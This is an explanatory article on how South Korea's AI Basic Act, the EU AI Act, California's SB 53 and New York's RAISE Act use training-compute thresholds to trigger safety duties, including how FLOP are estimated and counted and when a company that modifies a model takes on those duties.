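# Safety duties for AI models trained above a compute threshold

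## What is a compute threshold, and why would a law use one?

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to an AI system if training it took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations and two other conditions are met. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, monitor for safety incidents and respond to them, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

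A compute threshold is an amount of training compute at which a law's duties begin, or at which the law presumes that they do. Training compute is the total number of calculations run to fit an AI model gradually to a body of data. One such threshold is 10^26 calculations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* dates the first working compute threshold to October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The European Union adopted its AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, in June 2024. That year California's legislature also passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating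 in Seoul*, traces part of Article 32 of Korea's AI Act to SB 1047. The Korean Act, which Park and some other writers in English call the AI Framework Act, came fully into force on 22 January 2026.

### A total, not a speed

These laws measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers that the computer stores in a format with a movable decimal point. The laws count the total FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. Press accounts often confuse the two, and English summaries of the Korean rule have given its threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car travels and FLOP per second to its speed.

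*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through the conversion for one chip, the Nvidia A100, which was common in AI training at the time. An A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so a week of running at that rate comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. If the Korean threshold were mistakenly read as a speed, a company would need about 320 billion A100s running at once to reach it.

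People confuse the total number of operations with the speed of computing for two reasons. Many writers add an "s" to make "FLOP" plural, which makes it look like an abbreviation for the speed; Heim and Koessler advise leaving the "s" off. Some rules also concern speed. Executive Order 14110 required reporting on computing clusters above a certain capacity per second, and it set a separate threshold for training runs.

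### Estimating the total

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For a dense model, meaning one in which every part of the network works on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It costs about four more when the training procedure works backwards from the error to find out how the parameters should change.

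Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold used in Korea and California. A company could therefore owe duties for this model in the EU but none, based on compute, in Korea or California. A model with the same 400 billion parameters would reach 10^26 if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens. At their full rated speed, 10,000 A100 chips would take about 19 weeks to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

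Many recent models send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N in the formula should be the number of parameters used for each token, which can be far smaller than the advertised size. The formula also covers only the main training run, called pre-training. It leaves out fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks or habits. Korea and the EU both set their thresholds by cumulative compute, which includes later stages such as fine-tuning.

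### What more compute buys

Lawmakers are interested in training compute because of scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how far its predictions miss. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and as developers have used more compute for training, the error has fallen along a smooth, predictable curve. The curve holds when developers use the compute well, which mostly means enlarging the model and its training data in the right proportion. As loss has fallen, models have also tended to get better at concrete tasks, such as passing an exam or solving an arithmetic problem, though with jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication,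 and scores then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a near miss.

Scaling laws summarise past experiments, so the pattern may not last. Compute is also less directly tied to risk than to capability, because risk depends on who gets hold of a model and how well society can withstand misuse. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report from a technology think tank, calls for removing compute from Article 32.

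### The problem of timing

A regulator would like to know what a model can do, but some duties have to begin before anyone has measured that, such as assessing risk at the design stage and protecting the model from theft during training. Before training, there is no model to test. The number of users, which might indicate how much harm a failure could cause, is unknown until release.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. A run near the threshold can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so the company decides the size of the model and the quantity of data beforehand, and it can estimate the total compute from those two figures. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer that expects to cross the threshold can therefore put strong security around the training run from its first day.

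They find other advantages in the measure. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how many operations a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. Evasion is also costly. With a given set of training methods, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the line gets a weaker model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular benchmark and keep nearly all of the model's ability. (Better methods do reduce the compute that a given ability requires, which loosens the link over the years.)

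A high threshold also exempts university groups and small firms, which seldom have the money for such large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed an optimistic rental price for the chips and left out staff and all computing beyond the final large run, so the true cost of a model was higher. A fixed threshold will not exempt these groups forever, because the number of operations that a dollar buys had been doubling roughly every two years.

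The case for a compute threshold is mostly about timing and convenience. It would be much weaker if someone devised a test of dangerous capability that worked before training, or a cheap, quick test that was hard to game and could be run soon after training. For now, a regulator that wants duties to apply early has to choose models by some rough early sign, and compute is easy to check.

### What the line does in a law

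Legislators have put thresholds to work in different ways, and the differences matter to a company that finds itself near one.

In Korea, a system must meet the compute threshold for Article 32 to apply, but that alone is not enough. A system trained with less than 10^26 operations is exempt, however capable it is. A system above the threshold is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. California's threshold is also a necessary condition. Developers below such a threshold know they are exempt, but the regulator cannot apply the duties to a dangerous model that took little compute to train.

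The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the Union, if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but the burden of proof is on the company, not the European Commission.

A threshold can also serve as a first filter that picks out the few models that deserve closer review. The findings of that review then determine which safeguards are needed. Executive Order 14110 used its threshold almost entirely this way. A company that trained a model above 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Such filters are common in other fields. Heim and Koessler point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which starts a full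 ecological risk assessment only once the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level, and to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

Whether a threshold works as a filter depends on what happens after a model crosses it, so a threshold that serves as a condition or a presumption can also be a filter. The EU's presumption leads to model evaluations and risk assessments, and what the company must then fix depends largely on their results. Heim and Koessler propose as a rule of thumb that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the duty based on it should be. On that view, compute can justify notification, testing and a few precautions that the company may drop if they prove unnecessary, but it should not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. Most AI law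 should not depend on compute either. For example, discrimination by hiring software depends on how an employer uses the software, and copyright infringement can involve a model of any size.

### Models, systems and the companies responsible

A compute total describes a model, which is the trained network. People mostly encounter models inside systems, which are products that combine one or more models with other parts, such as an interface or a connection to other software. A single language model may be part of hundreds of systems, from translation apps to chatbots, according to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). BSA is the software industry's trade association, and the document is its filing on the science ministry's proposed rules for carrying out the article.

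A statute's wording can leave unclear whether its duties apply to models or to the systems built on them. Article 32 applies to an "AI system" whose training exceeded the threshold. The Act defines that term as any AI-based system that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given objective, according to the English translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). BSA complains that the ministry's draft does not settle the question, and asks the ministry to choose models. The answer could decide whether one company assesses one model or every maker of a product built on that model has to produce its own assessment.

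A developer trains a model or substantially changes it, while a deployer uses the model or offers it in a service. The EU calls the developer a "provider", and California calls it a "frontier developer". Korea divides its "AI business operators" into those that develop AI and those that use it to supply products or services. The law firm ZwillGen's guide *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one company can be both.

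The Korean category of "use" operator resembles the EU's deployer but differs from it. Park illustrates the difference with an example in which one firm develops hiring software, a second resells it, a third uses it to choose staff, and a job applicant is affected by the result.

| Party | Role under the EU AI Act | Role in Korea, as the ministry reads its Act |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that develops the software | Provider | Development operator and use operator |
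| Firm that resells it | Distributor | Use operator |
| Firm that hires with it | Deployer | User |
| Job applicant | Affected person | Affected person |

The hiring firm has duties under EU law, while Korean law treats it as a "user" whom the other companies must protect. This difference matters less for the compute rules because, according to Park's comparison, both laws place those safety duties on the developer. It still matters because a deployer can become a developer. Under the Korean draft, a company that retrains someone else's model so heavily that the result exceeds the compute threshold would take on all the Article 32 duties, including assessing risks from the original training. BSA objects that such a company had no part in that training and cannot inspect the data used for it.

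## Which laws use a compute threshold, and what else must be true?

Korea, the European Union, California and New York all attach safety duties to a compute threshold, but each also sets other conditions. All four consider the type of model and, depending on the jurisdiction, how advanced it is, how much harm it could do, or the company's revenue in the previous year. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

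| Law | Compute threshold | What else must be true | Who has the duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 32 | 10^26 FLOP | The AI uses the most advanced technology, and it poses a risk of broad and grave effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights | The developer or, under the ministry's draft rule, an operator whose substantial modification brings an AI within Article 32 | 22 January 2026 |
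| EU: AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | The model is general-purpose, and the provider has not persuaded the Commission to make an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold | The provider | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| California: SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The model is a broadly usable "foundation model". The stricter duties also require revenue above $500 million | The developer, from the start of training | 1 January 2026 |
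| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | The developer | 1 January 2027 |

### Korea's conditions on technology and risk

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree. *AI Basic Act Update* (Shin & Kim, 2026), a briefing from a Seoul law firm, summarises Article 24 of that Enforcement Decree, which sets the compute threshold and the conditions on technology and risk. An AI must meet all three tests to fall under Article 32, as the ZDNet Korea news report *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (Kim, 2026) also explains.

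Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the draft Decree fixed only the 10^26 figure. The Minister of Science and ICT was to announce the other criteria separately, taking into account the state of AI technology and the degree of risk. The final Decree makes those two considerations conditions in themselves, though a company cannot calculate either one.

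BSA quotes the technology condition as AI "constructed and operated" with the "most advanced AI technology". A model can stop meeting this condition when other models overtake it, even though its FLOP total never goes down. Suppose a company uses 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model in 2026 and still sells it three years later, when competitors have better designs. The model would still pass the compute test, but few people would call it the most advanced technology, and on a natural reading the company's Article 32 duties for it would end. An outdated model can still do harm, which is an argument against the condition. A company that used its compute badly and produced a mediocre model might fall outside the article from the day of release.

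The risk condition can exempt a model even if it is large and the best of its kind. For example, a model that only composes music might take 10^26 FLOP to train without endangering anyone's life. Whether Article 32 would cover it depends on how broadly the ministry reads "fundamental rights". BSA points out in its comments on incident reporting that the Korean constitution's list of these rights includes equality, privacy, freedom of occupation and the right of property. On that reading, even the music model might be covered because it could put many musicians out of work, and the condition would then exempt almost no models. A narrower reading, focused on death and injury, would exempt many more.

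English versions of the condition also differ in strength. Shin & Kim write that the AI must be "likely" to have the effects, whereas BSA writes that it must "pose a risk" of them, which is a much lower bar. BSA's wording is closer to the Korean, because the word in Kim's report, *uryeo*, means a concern that something may happen. Elsewhere in the same filing, however, BSA states that any AI trained above 10^26 FLOP is within scope, which contradicts its own account of the Decree. A company that relied on that statement would overlook two ways it might fall outside the scope.

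The ministry has suggested that no existing model meets the conditions. On 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, the head of its AI policy office told reporters that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도규제 아냐"* (2026). He added that the ministry would judge cumulative compute, technical level and other conditions together. After the Act took effect, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung wrote in a social media post that the duty was there in case superintelligent AI arrived suddenly, according to ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026). He wrote that even the world's leading companies had not reached that level, and that no superintelligent AI trained with a total of around 10^26 FLOP existed.

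These statements are hard to reconcile with the conditions. Some model is always the most advanced in the world, so the technology condition alone can never exclude every model. If the leading model of January 2026 had already passed 10^26 FLOP, only the risk condition could have excluded it. None of the published summaries of the Decree mentions superintelligence. If the ministry applied the vice minister's reading, Article 32 would cover no models until superintelligence arrived, however large and dangerous earlier models became.

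*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal essay on how to choose regulatory metrics, objects more generally to conditions like these. It argues that a law covering only some models needs clear criteria, and that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. The worry is fair, but Korea's vague conditions can only exempt models from the article, so the uncertainty falls on the few companies above the compute threshold, which can afford lawyers.

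South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT issued guidelines in January 2026 on how to decide whether Article 32 of the AI Basic Act applies and to whom, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*. ZwillGen describes the guidelines as interpretive and non-binding. The ministry also runs a help desk that answers questions about particular cases, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

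A developer that falls outside Article 32 may still have duties under other rules in the Act that have no compute threshold. Shin & Kim explain that a company offering generative AI must tell users about it and label its output. Separate rules cover "high-impact" AI, which the Act defines by its use in sensitive fields such as recruitment and loan screening.

### The EU's presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

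That definition resembles Korea's technology condition, but Korea requires a model to be state-of-the-art in addition to passing the compute test. The EU treats a model that passes the compute test as state-of-the-art, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities even if a dozen better models are available.

The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the AI evaluation organisation METR for laboratory staff, quotes the definition. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. A model that only predicts protein shapes would not count, however many FLOP its training used. The definition also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before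 putting them on the market.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company that has planned a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. With the notification, the provider can submit arguments that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, even though it meets the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification. Kodama and Chen call a successful argument a "waiver" from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

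The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that qualify under the capability test. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including training compute, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. A model counts as having a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

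The European Commission could designate a leading model as posing systemic risk even if it was built with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which the Korean and Californian compute rules could not cover. This makes the EU rule less predictable, because no developer of general-purpose models in the EU can be certain that it is exempt.

### Revenue tiers in California and New York

Kodama and Chen explain that California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. The model must be a foundation model, which is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so the music and protein models would fall outside this law too.

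A frontier developer with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has further duties. The statute counts affiliates' revenue, so a corporation cannot avoid these duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and publish certain information when it releases a new frontier model. It must not punish staff who report catastrophic risks. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company assesses catastrophic risk and protects its models. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers. The provision on fines, as Kodama and Chen quote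 it, names only large frontier developers.

A company's revenue indicates whether it can afford compliance staff, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with ten billion dollars from investors and no revenue could train the most powerful model in the world and stay in California's lighter tier. California also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion in a year does not become a large frontier developer until the following January. Neither the EU nor Korea makes its compute-based duties depend on revenue.

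The Californian law covers models that the public never sees. Its duties begin with training, and the summaries of internal use are meant for models that may never go on sale. The EU excludes models still in research, which suggests that its law does not cover such models. Korea's position is less clear, because Shin & Kim translate the Act's definition of an AI developer as a person who "develops and provides" AI. Under that wording, a company that trained an enormous model and kept it for its own engineers might not be a developer. Such a case is no longer unusual, given how much AI companies now use their own models to do research.

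The RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 used a threshold of $100 million in compute costs. The amended version follows California, with thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for a frontier developer and $500 million of revenue for a large one. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* describes the same split of duties, in which all frontier developers report incidents and only the large ones send quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen find the two laws "quite similar", except that New York's has a shorter reporting deadline and requires more detailed frameworks. Kim reports that New York had begun to register the companies concerned by mid-November 2026.

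Some of the four jurisdictions can change their thresholds more easily than others. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, while California and New York would each need a new statute. Korea's government can revise the Decree, and did so in July 2026. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists changes on public procurement, support for start-ups and help for vulnerable groups, and in August BSA still gave the threshold as 10^26. The threshold may yet change, because the ministry set up a working group in March 2026 to review the Act, and BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate criterion.

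### Where the American figures came from

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. One danger the order named, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, was that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design or acquire biological weapons. A specialised biological model can be useful for such work even if it is much smaller than a chatbot.

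The lower threshold for biological models ended when the 2023 US executive order on AI was revoked in January 2025, and none of the four later laws replaces it. A DNA model trained with 10^24 FLOP is far below the thresholds in Korea, California and New York. It is also below the EU's threshold, and the Commission could not designate it as a systemic-risk model because it is not general-purpose.

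California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, adopted the 10^26 threshold but covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million at market prices. The developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, protect the model against theft, and keep the ability to shut it down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 kept the compute threshold, dropped the release prohibition and the shutdown requirement, and replaced the cost condition with one based on the company's revenue.

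SB 1047 would also have set a numerical threshold for when a company that alters someone else's model becomes responsible for it. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as a new covered model, while one fine-tuned with less would have remained a "derivative" of the original. The question is still unresolved in Korea, where the ministry's draft rule depends on whether a modification is "substantial". BSA complains that the draft does not define the word.

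### One model under each law

A hypothetical company earned $50 million last year and has just trained a general-purpose language model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It plans to offer the model in all four jurisdictions and has no office in Korea. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so the run would have cost about $140 million that year. By 2026 it would cost about half as much, if the price of compute kept falling at the rate they assumed. Investors regularly put such sums into companies with modest sales, so the case is plausible.

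The EU treats this company most strictly. Its model was trained with twenty times the threshold amount of compute, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. Its small revenue does not exempt it. The company could claim an exception, but the claim would probably fail because a general-purpose language model of this size is close to the standard case legislators had in mind.

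Under California's law, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or sooner if someone's life is in immediate danger, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. Starting on 1 January 2027, New York's law will also require the company to report such incidents within 72 hours.

In Korea, the result depends on the two conditions that nobody can calculate. If the model is among the best available and millions of people use it for health or financial advice, the company probably has the same Article 32 duties as a much larger one. If the model is mediocre, the company may be exempt under the technology condition.

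A foreign company may also need a representative in Korea, who would submit its safety results to the ministry. According to the International Trade Administration, this requirement applies if the company reaches any of these thresholds: total revenue of one trillion won (about $662 million), revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or a million daily users in Korea. The imagined company is far below the first threshold, but it would pass the second if a seventh of its revenue came from AI services.

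At 2024 prices, the model's compute cost $140 million, well above SB 1047's cost threshold. At the estimated 2026 price of around $70 million, the same training run would have fallen below the threshold, so the bill would have exempted a model with identical abilities only because chips had become cheaper.

Small changes to the example would change the company's duties. If its revenue were $600 million, it would become a large frontier developer in California the following year, but its position in the EU would stay the same. If its revenue were unchanged but its training run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have compute-based duties only in the EU. That run would be just below the other laws' threshold, so a few months of further training could make those laws apply too.

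## How is the compute counted, and which models are over the line?

A total such as 9 × 10^25 FLOP depends on which operations the developer counted. If the developer left out those used to filter data or generate artificial training text, a fuller count might put the same model above 10^26. None of these laws comes with a complete list of what to count. The European Commission has published the most detailed guidance, while Korea's science ministry has proposed a broad rule with a vague exception.

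### What goes into the total

The Korean rule is in Article 3 of the Draft Notice, the ministry's 2026 draft on how to carry out the Article 32 duties. As BSA quotes it, the total includes "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Pre-processing means preparing the data before training, for example by running a small model over web pages to discard badly written ones. The company may exclude from the total computation that "made no substantial contribution to the actual improvement of the AI's capabilities".

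BSA objects that the draft does not define a substantial contribution. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a run, finds a mistake in the data, throws the result away and starts again. The finished model contains no part of the abandoned one, so the company would probably leave that run out of its total. The ministry could reply that the company found the mistake only because of the run, and that fixing it improved the finished model. For a company near the threshold, including the run could decide whether Article 32 applies.

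The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a general rule, with examples, that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, in particular any compute that directly updated its parameters. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission will follow the guidelines when it enforces the Act.

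The Commission's examples of what to count do not include reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is changed to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The changes clearly count, because they are updates to the parameters. The attempts probably count too, since the model could not have learned without them. However, the Commission lets providers leave out the training of a "reward model", a separate model that scores the attempts.

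Abandoned runs are also missing from the list. The nearest example is compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. An abandoned training run seems to fit that description, so an EU provider could probably leave it out of the count. If a run crashes and engineers resume it from a saved copy, the operations up to that copy should count, because their effect remains in the parameters.

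The Commission requires developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. Synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

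Discarded samples can make a large difference to the compute count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer keeps one in ten generated tokens, and the generating model is the same size as the one in training, each kept token takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, or 26 in all. In Korea, the developer might argue that the discarded samples made no substantial contribution, and count only 2 operations for generating the kept token and 6 for training on it. The total would then be 8, less than a third of the full count for this part of the training.

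California's SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The statute lists reinforcement learning explicitly, whereas in the EU a company has to infer from the Commission's examples whether it counts. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data or data preparation, so a company has less guidance on these than it would in the EU.

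### Measuring the total

An EU provider may use any method of estimation, as long as its best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30%. The European Commission describes two. One is the formula from the first section, which multiplies parameters by tokens by six. The other works from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

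For Nvidia's H100, a newer chip than the A100, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that training achieves half of it. At half the peak speed, 20,000 H100s running for 42 days would perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the same total as for the 400-billion-parameter model in the first section.

All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers involved. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, so using such numbers can make a training run shorter and cheaper, but it doesn't change the total number of operations.

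The 30% margin applies to the provider's reported figure. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. A model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold. The provider must record its assumptions and how uncertain they are. When it notifies the Commission, it must describe its method and give the total to two significant figures, though the second digit means little if the estimate may be off by 30%.

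The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main pre-training run begins. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use for the rest of the model's life, because the Commission treats all further training by the same provider as work on the same model. If a provider releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then updates it with 10^24 FLOP of further training every few months, the third update would take the model over the threshold, perhaps a year after its release.

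### A stricter proposal

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for rules of this kind. They worry mainly that companies will move work into whatever activities a rule exempts, so they would count everything a developer spends on making a model, including versions it trained and rejected. They would also count the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs help to train the new one, a technique called distillation. As an example of a narrow count, they cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which left out the teacher when it put the direct cost of its V3 model at under $6 million.

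Casper and colleagues criticise an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, for recommending that companies exclude recomputation (repeating a calculation to save memory) and abandoned branches of development from their compute counts. The Commission's later guidelines exempt recomputation, the training of teacher models and probably abandoned branches, so they include some of the exemptions that Casper and colleagues regard as loopholes.

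Casper and colleagues propose two exceptions of their own. A developer could leave out resources obtained free from others, such as an openly released model. The compute behind such a model is often hard to trace, and the model's abilities are already available to everyone. They suggest that this exception should not cover anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it and count only the second half of the training.

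The Commission, by contrast, counts the compute used to train any parameters a model inherits. This is the better rule for a law that uses compute as a sign of ability, because a model is just as capable whether its developer did the early training or downloaded the result.

Their other exception is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. A developer that had to count such work might do less of it. But companies could pass off ordinary development as safety work, so Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor can check. The Commission exempts testing and red-teaming, but a provider must count refusal training because that training updates the model's parameters.

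The remaining principles are that regulators should accept reasonable estimates, demand an itemised report that they can audit, and revise their standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. They should also set separate thresholds for cost and compute, since a company can shift from one to the other. For example, a company that pays people to write data instead of generating it spends much more money but avoids many operations. The itemised report would help Korea most, because an undefined exception would do less harm if companies had to list each item they left out and give a reason.

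| Computation | EU guidelines | Korea's Draft Notice | The seven principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, as updates to parameters | Counts, as training-related | Counts |
| Private synthetic samples that the developer discards | Counts | A company could argue for leaving it out | Counts |
| Abandoned training runs | Probably does not count | A company could argue for leaving it out | Counts |
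| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Unclear | Counts, unless the teacher came free from others |
| Tests and red-teaming | Does not count | Probably does not count | Does not count if it only reduces risk |
| Training in refusals | Counts | A company could argue for leaving it out | Does not count if it only reduces risk |
| Another company's openly released model | Counts | Apparently counts | Does not count |

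### When a second company trains the model further

The model that was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is below the Korean threshold. Suppose a second company obtains its parameters and trains it with another 7 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.06 × 10^26. It would need about 29 trillion tokens of data, nearly twice as many as the original developer used. The extra compute, far more than most fine-tuning uses, would cost about $49 million at the price Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024.

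In Korea, the first company still has no duties under Article 32. The second company has all the Article 32 duties if the other two conditions hold and the further training counts as a "substantial modification".

In the EU, the first company already has the duties for systemic-risk models, since 3.6 × 10^25 is above the threshold. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 3.6 × 10^25 is 1.2 × 10^25, and the second company has used almost six times that. Because the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the second company must notify the Commission. Each company then has duties for its own model.

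The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed limit, a company could become a provider by lightly retraining a very large model, yet remain exempt after extensively retraining a small one. If the model's size stays the same, a third of the compute covers a third of the tokens, or 5 trillion in this example.

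A modifier often does not know how much compute went into the original model. If it cannot find out or estimate the amount, the limit for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that added 5 × 10^24 FLOP to the model in the example would be exempt if it knew or could estimate the original total, but would otherwise become a provider. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure.

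It can also be unclear who has modified a model. Many companies fine-tune a model through its developer's online service without holding a copy of the parameters. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion, which it calls mainly forward-looking. It describes the criterion as "indicative", and the underlying question is whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model need only document the changes and the new training data. This limit on documentation does not remove the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

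Changing the numbers in the example shows a difference between the two approaches. The table assumes that the modifier knows the original total and that the model meets Korea's conditions on technology and risk.

| Original training | Further training | Total | EU: does the modifier become a provider? | Korea: does the modifier take on Article 32? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes, if the change is "substantial" |
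| 9.95 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 1.005 × 10^26 | No, the limit is 3.3 × 10^25 | Depends on the meaning of "substantial" |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | Yes, the limit is 5 × 10^25 | Apparently not, because Article 32 already covered the model |

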